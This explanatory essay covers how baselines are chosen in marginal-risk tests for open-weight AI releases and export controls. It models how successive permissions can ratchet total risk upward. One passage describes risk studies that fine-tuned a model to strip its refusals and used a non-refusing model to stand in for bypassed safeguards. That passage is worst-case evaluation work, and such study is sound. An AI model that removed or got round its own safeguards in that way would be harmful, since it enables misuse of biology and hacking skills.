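# Baseline ratchets in counterfactual tests for regulation and AI release

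## What counterfactual tests are and how their baselines are chosen

A counterfactual test judges an action by comparing the world with it to the world without it. Regulators use such tests when they license exports, clear medical devices and permit pollution, and AI companies now use them to decide whether to publish a new model. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, so OpenAI cannot in practice undo the release. The company's risk study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), compared it with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The study found that gpt-oss-120b might add a little biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to the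 decision to release it. Nine months later, gpt-oss-120b was one of three open models against which testers measured a new coding model for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). They found no frontier risk beyond what the "ecosystem" already posed, and Meta gave that as its reason for publishing the weights.

Meta could have left out gpt-oss-120b and reached the same verdict on cybersecurity, because Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model in the same comparison, matched or beat Meta's model overall on all four cybersecurity tests. Still, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b because it added little, and that model then became part of the baseline for Meta's release.

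### Marginal risk and total risk

A counterfactual test compares something new with a baseline, which can be a state of the world, a product or the set of available items. Marginal risk is the risk an item adds to a stated baseline. Total risk, which some writers call absolute risk, is the combined risk from everything available.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would be 1.0% in a world without AI models, is 3.0% with the models now available, and would be 3.1% if a new model were released. The new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is today's models and 2.1 points if the baseline is a world without AI models. Total risk is 3.1% either way. A regulator who refuses any model that adds more than half a percentage point would approve this one under the first baseline and refuse it under the second.

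Neither calculation is wrong, but each leaves something out. The new model looks harmless when compared with today's models, even though the total risk may already be more than anyone would have accepted at the outset. Comparing it with a world without AI counts 2 points of risk against it that other models created and that would remain if the regulator rejected it.

### Why regulators and companies use them

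Total risk is hard to quantify. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for estimating their probability. Comparing two models is easier, since anyone with access to both can run them on the same test. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, also relies on comparison, but for more ordinary deployments. The true outcomes may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known, so the organization estimates the difference between the old system and the new one.

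Nobody knows how much danger a given score on a biology test represents. This hardly matters if a new model and an old one score the same, because the new model then probably adds little danger, whatever the score represents. But if the new model scores five points higher, nobody knows how much danger those points add. Counterfactual tests are therefore most convincing when they find no difference.

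Counterfactual tests also help prevent controls that achieve nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the open internet. Withholding the model would leave that information available and deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool. This argument assumes that a person denied one source would easily find and switch to another, which Williams and colleagues doubt is always true.

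Counterfactual tests can also make regulatory burdens more proportionate. Under a uniform rule, a small laboratory that publishes a model weaker than a dozen others would carry the same burden as a company at the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead scales the burden by marginal risk, placing the heaviest requirements, including third-party audit and continuous monitoring after release, on open models that exceed the best closed ones.

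Such comparisons are much older than AI. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This requirement tightens as trains get safer, because the reference is the safety already achieved. AI releases, however, are usually compared with the dangerous capability already available, so developers are allowed to release more dangerous systems as that capability grows.

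### The possible baselines for an AI model

Developers and researchers have used or proposed at least five baselines.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Effect of later releases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | People working with web search, textbooks and ordinary software | None in principle |
| The technology of a stated year | Whatever was available in, say, 2023 | None |
| The developer's previous model | The same company's last version | Moves with each of that company's releases |
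| A competitor's model | A rival model of similar capability, with whatever safeguards it has | Moves when the rival releases a stronger model or weakens its safeguards |
| The most capable open-weight model | The strongest model anyone can download on the day of the decision | Moves whenever any developer sets a new open-weight record |

A fixed baseline is tied to a stated date, product or condition, such as the technology of 2023, and later permissions do not change it. A moving baseline is updated before each decision to include whatever has become available since the last one. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make a similar distinction between a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety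 policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. This is a serious omission because a claim such as "no material uplift" has no definite meaning until the developer names the baseline.

DeepSeek named its baselines in a policy it posted on December 3, 2026. They are the strongest open-weight model available at the time and the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for each area of risk, and that a model below the open-weight baseline can be released. By December 4, the policy was no longer on DeepSeek's website, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

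### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b helps show how much the choice of baseline matters, because Wallace and colleagues compared the same model with several baselines. They tested a version close to the released one and a version that had gone through "malicious fine-tuning", further training meant to remove the model's refusals and increase its skill in biology and hacking as much as OpenAI's own methods could.

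With other open-weight models as the baseline, the fine-tuned version was generally the most capable in biology. It was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on tacit laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on questions about protocols, and ahead of every other model by a statistically significant margin on a new troubleshooting benchmark. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified version without browsing. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk minimal. They noted that they had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way and so had underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities.

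The fine-tuned version scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the in-house biology tests and lower on the others, so there was hardly any increase over that baseline. But the study used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by bypassing the safeguards. If the baseline had been o3 as ordinary customers used it, the increase from a freely downloadable model would probably have looked larger.

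The fine-tuned model outperformed human experts on a set of long written answers but did worse than they did at debugging laboratory protocols.

The study's baselines did not include a novice with only the tools of 2023. If the open models of 2025 added any risk themselves, the increase in risk over 2023 would be larger than the increase over those models by an unknown amount, because it would include their contribution too.

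Comparing models only with one another can also miss a danger they share. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models of the time all scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. When models score this similarly, the differences between them are near zero, however dangerous their shared level of capability is.

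The two baselines give more sharply different results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Forkast reported that in a preliminary assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, against 24% for the previous open-weight model. It also reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while American frontier models reached 28.5. These are different tests, so the comparison is loose. Even so, an official comparing K3 with earlier open-weight models would see a clear advance in what anyone can download, while one comparing it with closed models would see that it was well behind the leaders.

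### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors brought marginal risk to the center of the open-model debate in February 2024. People were then arguing about whether open models would help bioterrorists, hackers and fraudsters, and Kapoor and colleagues thought the argument had gone in circles because each study examined a different part of the problem. They defined marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other relevant reference point. For any given kind of misuse, they asked analysts to work through six steps:

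1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk of open models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven published studies against these steps, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could fine-tune open models to depict specific people and plausible defenses seemed hard.

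The baseline in the second and third steps is a world without open models as a class, and one more open release does not change it. Kapoor and colleagues also allowed other reference points, including hypothetical ones, such as offering the same model only through a controlled online service. The recent release decisions apply a narrower test of what one open model adds to the other open models. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports no material uplift beyond what the open-weight ecosystem already offers. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the same company calls this type of finding "important but not sufficient", because a model that is no more capable than its rivals may still make a harmful capability easier to use.

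Kapoor and colleagues listed three limits of their framework. It does not weigh risks against the benefits of release, does not cover risks nobody has thought of, and does not by itself get developers and platforms to coordinate. They did not list the accumulation of risk over successive releases.

The paper's evidence about AI is now out of date. Its examples of open models include Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and it identified no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. By April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. The paper's vocabulary is still in use, and much of its original complaint still applies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites the 2024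 paper and still describes the counterfactual risk of open models as unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### The question a moving baseline raises

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk much as Kapoor and colleagues do, but warns that small increases can add up over time to a substantial increase in overall risk. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss rests on "a moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

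The worry is a baseline ratchet, in which each permission enlarges the baseline and so makes the next permission easier to justify. Whether these small steps add up to a large one depends on conditions that a formal model can make exact. A baseline can also move for an innocent reason. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of hard drives, an updated baseline reflects that fact, and refusing to permit the next model will not restore the conditions of 2023. The question is whether updating the baseline weakens the control that the test is meant to support, or only reflects how much control has already been lost.

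## How small permissions add up when each one moves the baseline

A simple model shows how far a series of small permissions can raise total risk. Let B be the set of items already available, and let H(B) be the harm expected from all of them together in a year. A regulator permits a new item, x, if its marginal risk is no larger than a tolerance, e:

H(B with x) − H(B) ≤ e

Once the regulator permits x, it joins B, and the next applicant's item faces the larger set.

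Each permission can raise harm by at most the tolerance, e, so n permissions can raise it by at most n × e. The actual increase is usually smaller, because many items add less than e and some add nothing. But the rule limits only how much harm each permission can add, not the number of permissions, so the total increase has no limit.

A tolerance of zero would keep harm from rising if evaluations could detect arbitrarily small differences, but none can. If the available tests miss any increase below half a point, a regulator with zero tolerance will still permit items that each add just under half a point. Twenty of them could add almost 10 points without any evaluation detecting an increase.

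### When only the most capable item matters

Suppose first that harm depends only on the most capable item available. This is roughly true when a hacker can choose freely among ten tools, because the hacker will use the best one and the other nine add no harm.

Suppose the best available item is at level 10, harm is measured in the same points, and the regulator tolerates an increase of up to 2 points. A developer offers an item at level 12. It adds 2 points, so the regulator permits it, and it becomes the new baseline. The next item, at level 14, also adds 2 points and passes. After ten such steps, harm has reached 30. If a developer had offered the level-30 item at the start, the regulator would have refused it for adding 20 points.

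This happens because the baseline moves. An item at level 14 adds 4 points when the best alternative is at 10, but only 2 when the best alternative is at 12. If the baseline were fixed at 10, the regulator would permit the first item, at 12, and refuse the second, at 14, because it is 4 points above the baseline. Harm would stay at 12 no matter how many developers applied.

### When harms add together

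Accidents often behave differently. If every new product brings in new users, and each user has a small chance of causing an accident, the harms from the products add up. Suppose harm again starts at 10 and ten new products add 1 point each. All ten pass a test with a tolerance of 2, and harm reaches 20.

A fixed baseline does not help here, because the regulator compares the original world, at 10, with the original world plus one new item, at 11. This comparison leaves out the other nine new items, so each of the ten passes. To stop the series, the regulator needs a cumulative cap, which limits the sum of all permitted increases since a fixed starting point. With a cap of 5 points, the first five items pass and the sixth fails.

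| Rule | Only the best item matters (ten items, at levels 12, 14, ... 30) | Harms add (ten items, 1 point each) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, tolerance of 2 | All ten pass; harm reaches 30 | All ten pass; harm reaches 20 |
| Baseline fixed at 10, tolerance of 2 | One passes; harm reaches 12 | All ten pass; harm reaches 20 |
| Moving baseline, tolerance of 2, cumulative cap of 5 | Two pass; harm reaches 14 | Five pass; harm reaches 15 |

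Harms that simply add do not create a baseline ratchet in the strict sense. The baseline moves, but each item adds 1 point whatever came before it, so no permission makes the next one easier to justify. The total still grows, and a regulator who looks only at marginal risk will miss it. Many products probably combine the two patterns, because an attacker picks the best product for the attack while ordinary users have accidents with all of them. How much accidents add to the total also depends on where a new product's users come from. If they only switch from an old product to an equally safe new one, total harm does not change.

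A moving baseline can even be stricter than a fixed one when items are more dangerous in combination. Suppose one tool designs a harmful device and another manufactures it cheaply. Each adds 1 point of harm alone, but together they add 6. Both tools pass against a fixed baseline, and harm rises by 6 points. With a moving baseline, the first tool passes but the second fails, because it adds 5 points to a world that already contains the first.

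### Smaller steps and more developers

Halving the tolerance may not slow developers down. With a tolerance of 1 instead of 2, they need twenty steps instead of ten to get from 10 to 30, which takes ten more years if they apply once a year. But they can avoid this delay by splitting each upgrade in two and applying twice as often. A lower tolerance halts the series only if it is smaller than the smallest improvement developers can bring to market. A developer with a level-30 item also has a reason to submit intermediate versions that nobody particularly wants, because each one makes the next easier to approve.

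Harm can rise faster when there are more developers, because each release is a separate decision. Under a tolerance of 2 points per release, one developer that releases two items a year can raise harm by at most 4 points a year, and five such developers can raise it by 20. If they take turns, each release is compared with the previous developer's release, so one developer's consecutive releases can be 10 points apart while the test shows an increase of only 2. A baseline tied to the developer's own previous model would have revealed the larger jump.

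These limits assume that every item entering the baseline has passed the test. Suppose four of the five developers apply the test carefully and the fifth releases a level-25 item without assessing it. The other four can then release items at level 27, even if the highest level available the day before was 12. With a shared moving baseline, the careful developers' limits therefore depend on what the least careful developer releases.

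### The conditions for a ratchet

A baseline ratchet can raise harm without limit only under three conditions. Permitted items must enter the baseline and reduce the measured increase in harm from later ones, the permissions must be hard to reverse, and there must be no other limit on total harm.

A fixed baseline removes the first condition, as the hacker example showed. Removing the second requires both the power to recall products and a measurement of total harm. A regulator with that power could let harm rise from 10 to 16, decide that this is too much, and withdraw everything above level 12. But a regulator that examines only new items has no occasion to do this, because it sees an acceptable increase of 2 points each time and never measures the total rise of 6. Measuring the total is not enough for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it.

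A cumulative cap removes the third condition, but a natural ceiling on capability or adaptation by defenders between decisions can also limit the total. If better defenses lower harm by 1 point after each permission, ten permissions of 2 points each raise harm from 10 to 20 instead of 30. If defenses lower it by 2 points each time, harm ends where it began. Danger therefore may not have grown even after a long series of permissions.

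### How much of the growth the permissions caused

Even when harm has grown, the permissions may not be the reason. Suppose a regulator permits one item at the start of each year, each adds 2 points of harm, and harm depends only on the best item. After ten years, harm has risen from 10 to 30, and the regulator's files contain ten findings of a 2-point increase. How much of the 20-point rise the permissions caused depends on what suppliers outside the regulator's control would have done without them.

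| Level that outside suppliers would have reached after ten years | Growth that would have come anyway | Growth caused by the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 24 | 14 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 0, apart from earlier arrival |

In the last row, suppose that outside suppliers match each permitted item six months later. The permissions then do not raise the final level of harm, but they bring each increase forward by six months, which can matter if defenders need the time.

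The ten findings are the same in all three rows. In the middle row, for example, the outside suppliers improve by 1.4 points a year but stay behind the permitted items, so the permitted items set the baseline every time. Each finding compares two worlds that differ by one item, so no single finding measures the effect of the whole series. To measure that, the regulator has to compare the actual world with one in which it refused all ten items.

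The outside suppliers' observed level can also overstate the baseline, because they may have learned from the permitted items. Suppose they have reached level 24, but 5 of their 14 points of progress came from copying what the regulator allowed. Without the permissions they would have reached only 19, so the permissions caused 11 points of growth, not the 6 measured against level 24.

Each developer can be right that the harm from its release "would have happened anyway", even when the developers could have prevented that harm by all holding back. Suppose the best available item is at level 10 and two developers each have a level-30 item ready. Each expects the other to release, so it includes the rival's item in its baseline and correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both release, and harm rises from 10 to 30. If only one had held back, harm would still have risen to 30,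 but if both had, it would have stayed at 10. A baseline that includes expected releases can therefore lead to the whole rise in one step.

### How a ratchet differs from similar processes

Several older ideas also describe small steps that lead to a large, unwanted change. They involve different mistakes, so they call for different remedies.

The economist Alfred E. Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) uses the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people traveled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters. No traveler had chosen to lose the train when deciding how to make a single trip. Kahn's general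 point was that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a change a hundred times as large, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for the large change.

Kahn's Ithaca example is closer to the case in which harms add, since each lost fare took a little more revenue from the railway and nobody applied a test or updated a baseline. Travelers deciding whether to drive could not see or control everyone else's trips, but a regulator that rules on every application can remedy the problem by keeping a running total.

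The ecologist William Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to land. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland as owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked, though he offered no survey evidence. He wanted higher levels of government to set limits for the lower ones, and the higher levels would have to impose any cumulative cap. He was not hopeful, because politicians and planners find it much easier to decide about one tract than to adopt a plan for a whole region.

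**Tolerance of small changes.** *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, examines how one legal change can make further changes more likely. One mechanism relies on inattention: people with limited time ignore the move from 0 to A and then from A to B, although they would have resisted a direct move from 0 to E. Journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Voters defer to experts and institutions when little seems to be at stake, and legislators who want to look moderate avoid fighting over details.

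More attention would fix this problem, but not a baseline ratchet. In the hacker example, the regulator studies every application and measures every increase correctly, yet harm still triples because the regulator is making the wrong comparison.

Volokh's account of court precedents comes closer to a moving baseline. A judge who sees that earlier courts imposed liability in four similar cases may quickly accept liability in any case between them, and will look harder at a case far from the rest. Each accepted case can then serve as a comparison for the next, so courts may extend a rule from A to D in steps although none would have gone there directly. Judges also tend to describe the broadened rule as if it had always been that broad. A court that does this forgets where the rule started, and so can't measure how much it has changed in total.

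Volokh calls the mechanism plausible but "far from a certain one" in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, part of a version of the article serialized on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Another installment, *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, gives the counterexample of voters who resist any tax increase. A government may then find it easier to raise a rate from 20% to 40% in one fight than in ten fights over 2 points each. Those voters are free to oppose every small increase, but a regulator bound by a marginal test must permit each step that meets the tolerance, however suspicious it has become of the series.

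The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term **normalization of deviance** in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after the rubber O-rings sealing its booster joints failed. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When engineers first found erosion, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying. They then took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's "experience base", its record of damage that shuttles had survived, to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit larger deviations. After a launch in January 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring and reached the backup, but they judged the primary ring's erosion to be within the experience base. NASA later accepted strikes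 by insulating foam in much the same way, until one destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

This resembles a ratchet because each time NASA accepted O-ring damage, it widened the standard for the next decision. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, writes that every safe return reinforced the belief that the flaws did not threaten the flight. But a flight with damaged O-rings did not make the world more dangerous for the next shuttle, and NASA could have grounded the fleet at any time, as it did for other faults. The baseline moved in NASA's judgments and records, much as it does in shifting baseline syndrome, in which people take the depleted nature they grew up with as normal. When a developer releases a product, by contrast, the set of available products changes. NASA's engineers also misjudged the danger because they never understood why the damage was occurring, whereas a ratchet can happen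 without such a mistake.

The evidence for Vaughan's account is detailed but comes from fewer sources than it may seem. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that makes this argument, so the chapter does not independently confirm her earlier work. Not every step was small, either. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers, relying on data from earlier flights, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. Years of accepted erosion help explain why the managers were willing to launch, but a rule against large departures from past experience would have stopped them.

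Governments deliberately lock in a series of steps when they put ratchet clauses in trade agreements. The European Commission's *Ratchet clause* gives the example of a country that commits to allowing 30% foreign ownership of domestic companies and later decides on its own to allow 40%. Under a ratchet clause, it cannot then lower the limit below 40%. The commitment thus rises with the country's actual openness and never falls. A ratchet clause can take effect later than the rest of the agreement. The WTO Center's *Official letter No. 2538/BCT-DB notes the Ratchet principle* reports that the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership took effect for Vietnam in January 2019, but that its ratchet for services and investment applied only from January 2022.

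A trade ratchet clause makes each step permanent by treaty, whereas the release of an open-weight model is permanent in practice. The clause also does not bring about the next step. A country at 40% has no duty to allow 50%, and being only 10 points higher does not make 50% acceptable under the clause. If anything, a government that knows it cannot turn back has reason to think harder before opening further. It also keeps some room to regulate what it has opened. The European Commission's *Positive and negative listing* explains that countries may still adopt rules that do not discriminate against foreign firms, such as capital requirements for banks.

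## Export controls: when goods already on the market set the limit

Governments require export licenses for many goods with both civilian and military uses, such as fast computers. Refusing a license protects the exporting country only if the buyer cannot get an equivalent product elsewhere. Otherwise, the exporter only loses a sale. American law has therefore long included a counterfactual test called foreign availability, which compares a controlled item with what the buyer could get from suppliers outside the United States.

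The baseline of this test moves whenever foreign suppliers improve, but it doesn't count what American companies sell. When presidents raised the limits on computer exports in the 1990s, they relied on looser tests that also counted American sales.

### How a foreign availability determination works

The Export Administration Act of 1979, reproduced with its amendments in *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations*, barred the President from controlling exports of goods that were available abroad without restriction, in enough quantity and of good enough quality to defeat the control's purpose. The President could keep the control anyway if removing it would harm national security or foreign policy. *Digitizing Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Congress replaced the long-expired Act in 2018. In June 2026, the Code of Federal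 Regulations still contained the procedure for applying this test, in Title 15, Part 768, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The procedure applies only to national security controls, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, alongside Russia and China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, runs the procedure. After BIS refuses a license, the exporter has 90 days to claim that the buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere. Any exporter can also ask BIS at any time to decontrol an item, which means removing the license requirement altogether. The evidence can be fairly modest, such as foreign catalogs, photographs, trade magazine articles or eyewitness statements. Under the 1979 Act, the Secretary of Commerce had to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable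 evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them.

BIS then announces the inquiry and gathers information from industry, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and State. The item must meet four criteria:

1. **Available in fact.** The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country. Sales receipts, shipping documents or local advertisements can help to show this.
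2. **From a non-US source.** The supplier is outside the jurisdiction of the United States.
3. **In sufficient quantity.** There is enough to make the American control ineffective. For a controlled country, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential.
4. **Of comparable quality.** The foreign item has the characteristics for which the United States controls the American one, and resembles it in function, technology, performance, maintenance needs and service life.

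Under the third criterion, a few foreign sales do not end a control. If a country's armed forces need 500 machines and foreign suppliers can deliver only 50, the American control still matters for the other 450.

The Secretary has four months to decide on an exporter's claim and must publish the result within five. If the item meets all four criteria, the Secretary approves the license or decontrols the item, unless the President intervenes. For controlled countries, the procedure also allows up to four months for review by CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their controls until 1994. Under the Act, if the Secretary missed the publication deadline, the department could no longer require a license for those goods.

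When BIS decontrols an item because of foreign availability, it must also decontrol similar items that do not exceed that item's technical specifications, so one decision can free many products. A country that can buy the better item abroad gains little from an inferior American one.

### Features that resist a ratchet

Only non-US sources count, so an exporter cannot cite its own earlier sales, or an American competitor's, as proof that a control has become useless. Items the government permits therefore do not enter the baseline, which removes one of the conditions for a baseline ratchet.

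American exports can still enter the baseline indirectly, through foreign products that copy or contain them. BIS asks exporters how much the foreign item relies on American technology and what American parts it contains, but the four criteria for foreign availability do not expressly exclude such items.

Part 768 also guards against a series of small licenses. Exporters might apply to sell a country ten machines at a time, with no single sale making much difference. Under the regulation, the procedure is not meant to end a control by "incrementally providing a country with amounts that, taken together, would constitute a sufficient quantity". The Secretary also may not approve a refused license because of foreign availability if that approval would itself make the control ineffective. These limits work somewhat like a cumulative cap, although the regulation gives no number and officials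 must judge when total sales are too high.

Even when foreign availability exists, the President can keep the control for six months on national security grounds. The government must then negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the foreign supply. The President can extend the period by 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must decontrol the item. The government therefore has up to 18 months to change the baseline before it has to accept it, though American companies may lose sales to foreign rivals in the meantime. This arrangement could also serve as a model for AI.

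BIS can also recommend restoring a control if the foreign supply later ends. A restored control can still limit a country's use of machine tools, which wear out and need spare parts, but it has much less effect on knowledge or software the country already has.

### Indexing and controllability

Under the 1979 Act, American progress could also end a control on an older product, even if no foreign company could supply it. The Act's "indexing" clause let the Secretary raise the performance level for licensing every year, so that controls would lapse as goods became obsolete for national security purposes. Goods below the new level came off the control list unless another agency objected and the Secretary agreed to keep them on it. The weakness of this approach is that a machine may be obsolete for the American military but still valuable to a country with weaker computers.

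A product passes a "controllability" test if officials could keep it from reaching the wrong buyers, whoever made it. If American companies have sold thousands of small computers through dealers around the world, officials may be unable to track them all. American sales count in this test because a computer is equally hard to trace whether it came from California or Japan.

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the most influential controllability study, Stanford University's *Building on the Basics*, before they revised the computer controls in 1996. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a range within which a control could be both feasible and useful. They measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

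The bottom of the range was the level below which the government could not realistically control computers. Goodman and colleagues put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The top depended on the military uses that needed more computing power than the bottom level. They found one group of uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, mostly in research and development, and another at about 10,000, including battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. They advised the government to set the threshold near the top or the bottom, depending on how cautious it wanted to be, and to repeat the analysis at least once a year.

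This method justifies raising a threshold only while some important military use remains above the uncontrollable level. If that level passes them all, the range disappears, and so does the reason for the control. The study forecast that the level would pass both groups of military uses before 2000. But military uses also change, because weapons designers find new uses for faster machines once they have them.

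The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO found that the study assumed American computers became uncontrollable after companies had sold them openly for two years, because by then customers would be replacing the machines and the original sellers might not know where the old ones had gone. Under this assumption, every fast machine that American companies could sell freely would become part of the baseline two years later. GAO also found that the study gave no empirical evidence or analysis to support its conclusion about controllability. For example, the study suggested that tracking might become difficult at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand.

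The Commerce Department defended the approach by calling foreign availability an outdated "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. GAO replied that the concept was still in the law. It also quoted the department's own March 1998 annual report, which said the key to effective controls was to set them above foreign availability.

### The computer thresholds from 1992 to 2002

Exporters generally needed a license to ship computers rated above a certain number of MTOPS. The main purpose was to keep powerful machines from foreign weapons programs, which could use them to simulate nuclear explosions or design submarines.

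The 1996 rules divided countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer without a license to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan. Sales to the second tier needed a license only above a high threshold. The third tier included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had separate thresholds for civilian and military buyers until August 2000. The rules essentially banned exports to the fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea.

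McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), traces the threshold from 1992. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives the official levels for August 2000 and January 2001, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) covers the January 2002 increase. The table's thresholds from 1995 on are those for the third tier.

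| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | Starting level |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Slower machines widely available and hard to control; limits to match each country's risk |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Rapid technological change |
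| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | A 26,000-MTOPS machine expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Better technology, mass-market conditions and foreign availability |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Servers of about 190,000 MTOPS expected in early 2002 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and the last four increases came within two years. In principle, the Commerce Department wanted it just above what risky buyers could get from non-US sources, but at least two of the increases were based on expected products that were not yet widely on sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because it was slightly above the 26,000-MTOPS machine the industry expected to sell some months later. Including expected products in the baseline lets the threshold rise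 before anyone knows whether those products will arrive.

### The reports to Congress and the audits

The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for working out whether a buyer in the third tier was civilian or military. American companies then exported computers without the required licenses, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Late in 1997, Congress passed a defense law for fiscal year 1998 that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a license.

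The law also required the President to justify every increase to Congress in a report. The report had to cover the availability of the newly exempt computers from other countries, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. At first the notification level could not rise until six months after the report, but by January 2001 the wait was 60 days.

As GAO described it in 2002, the law required the President to examine computers between the old threshold and the proposed one, which made it a marginal test with a moving baseline. The figures for August 2000 show how much such a test can leave out. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Only 47 of them ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new threshold opened to civilian buyers.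 The other 125 ran on slower machines, which civilian buyers could already get without a license.

The President's report did not meet even the marginal test. GAO found that it mentioned only 22 of the 172 applications and did not explain how any of them would affect American security. The President's report argued instead that most countries in the second and third tiers had little experience with such applications, but it acknowledged that Russia and China had the expertise to use fast computers for submarines and advanced aircraft.

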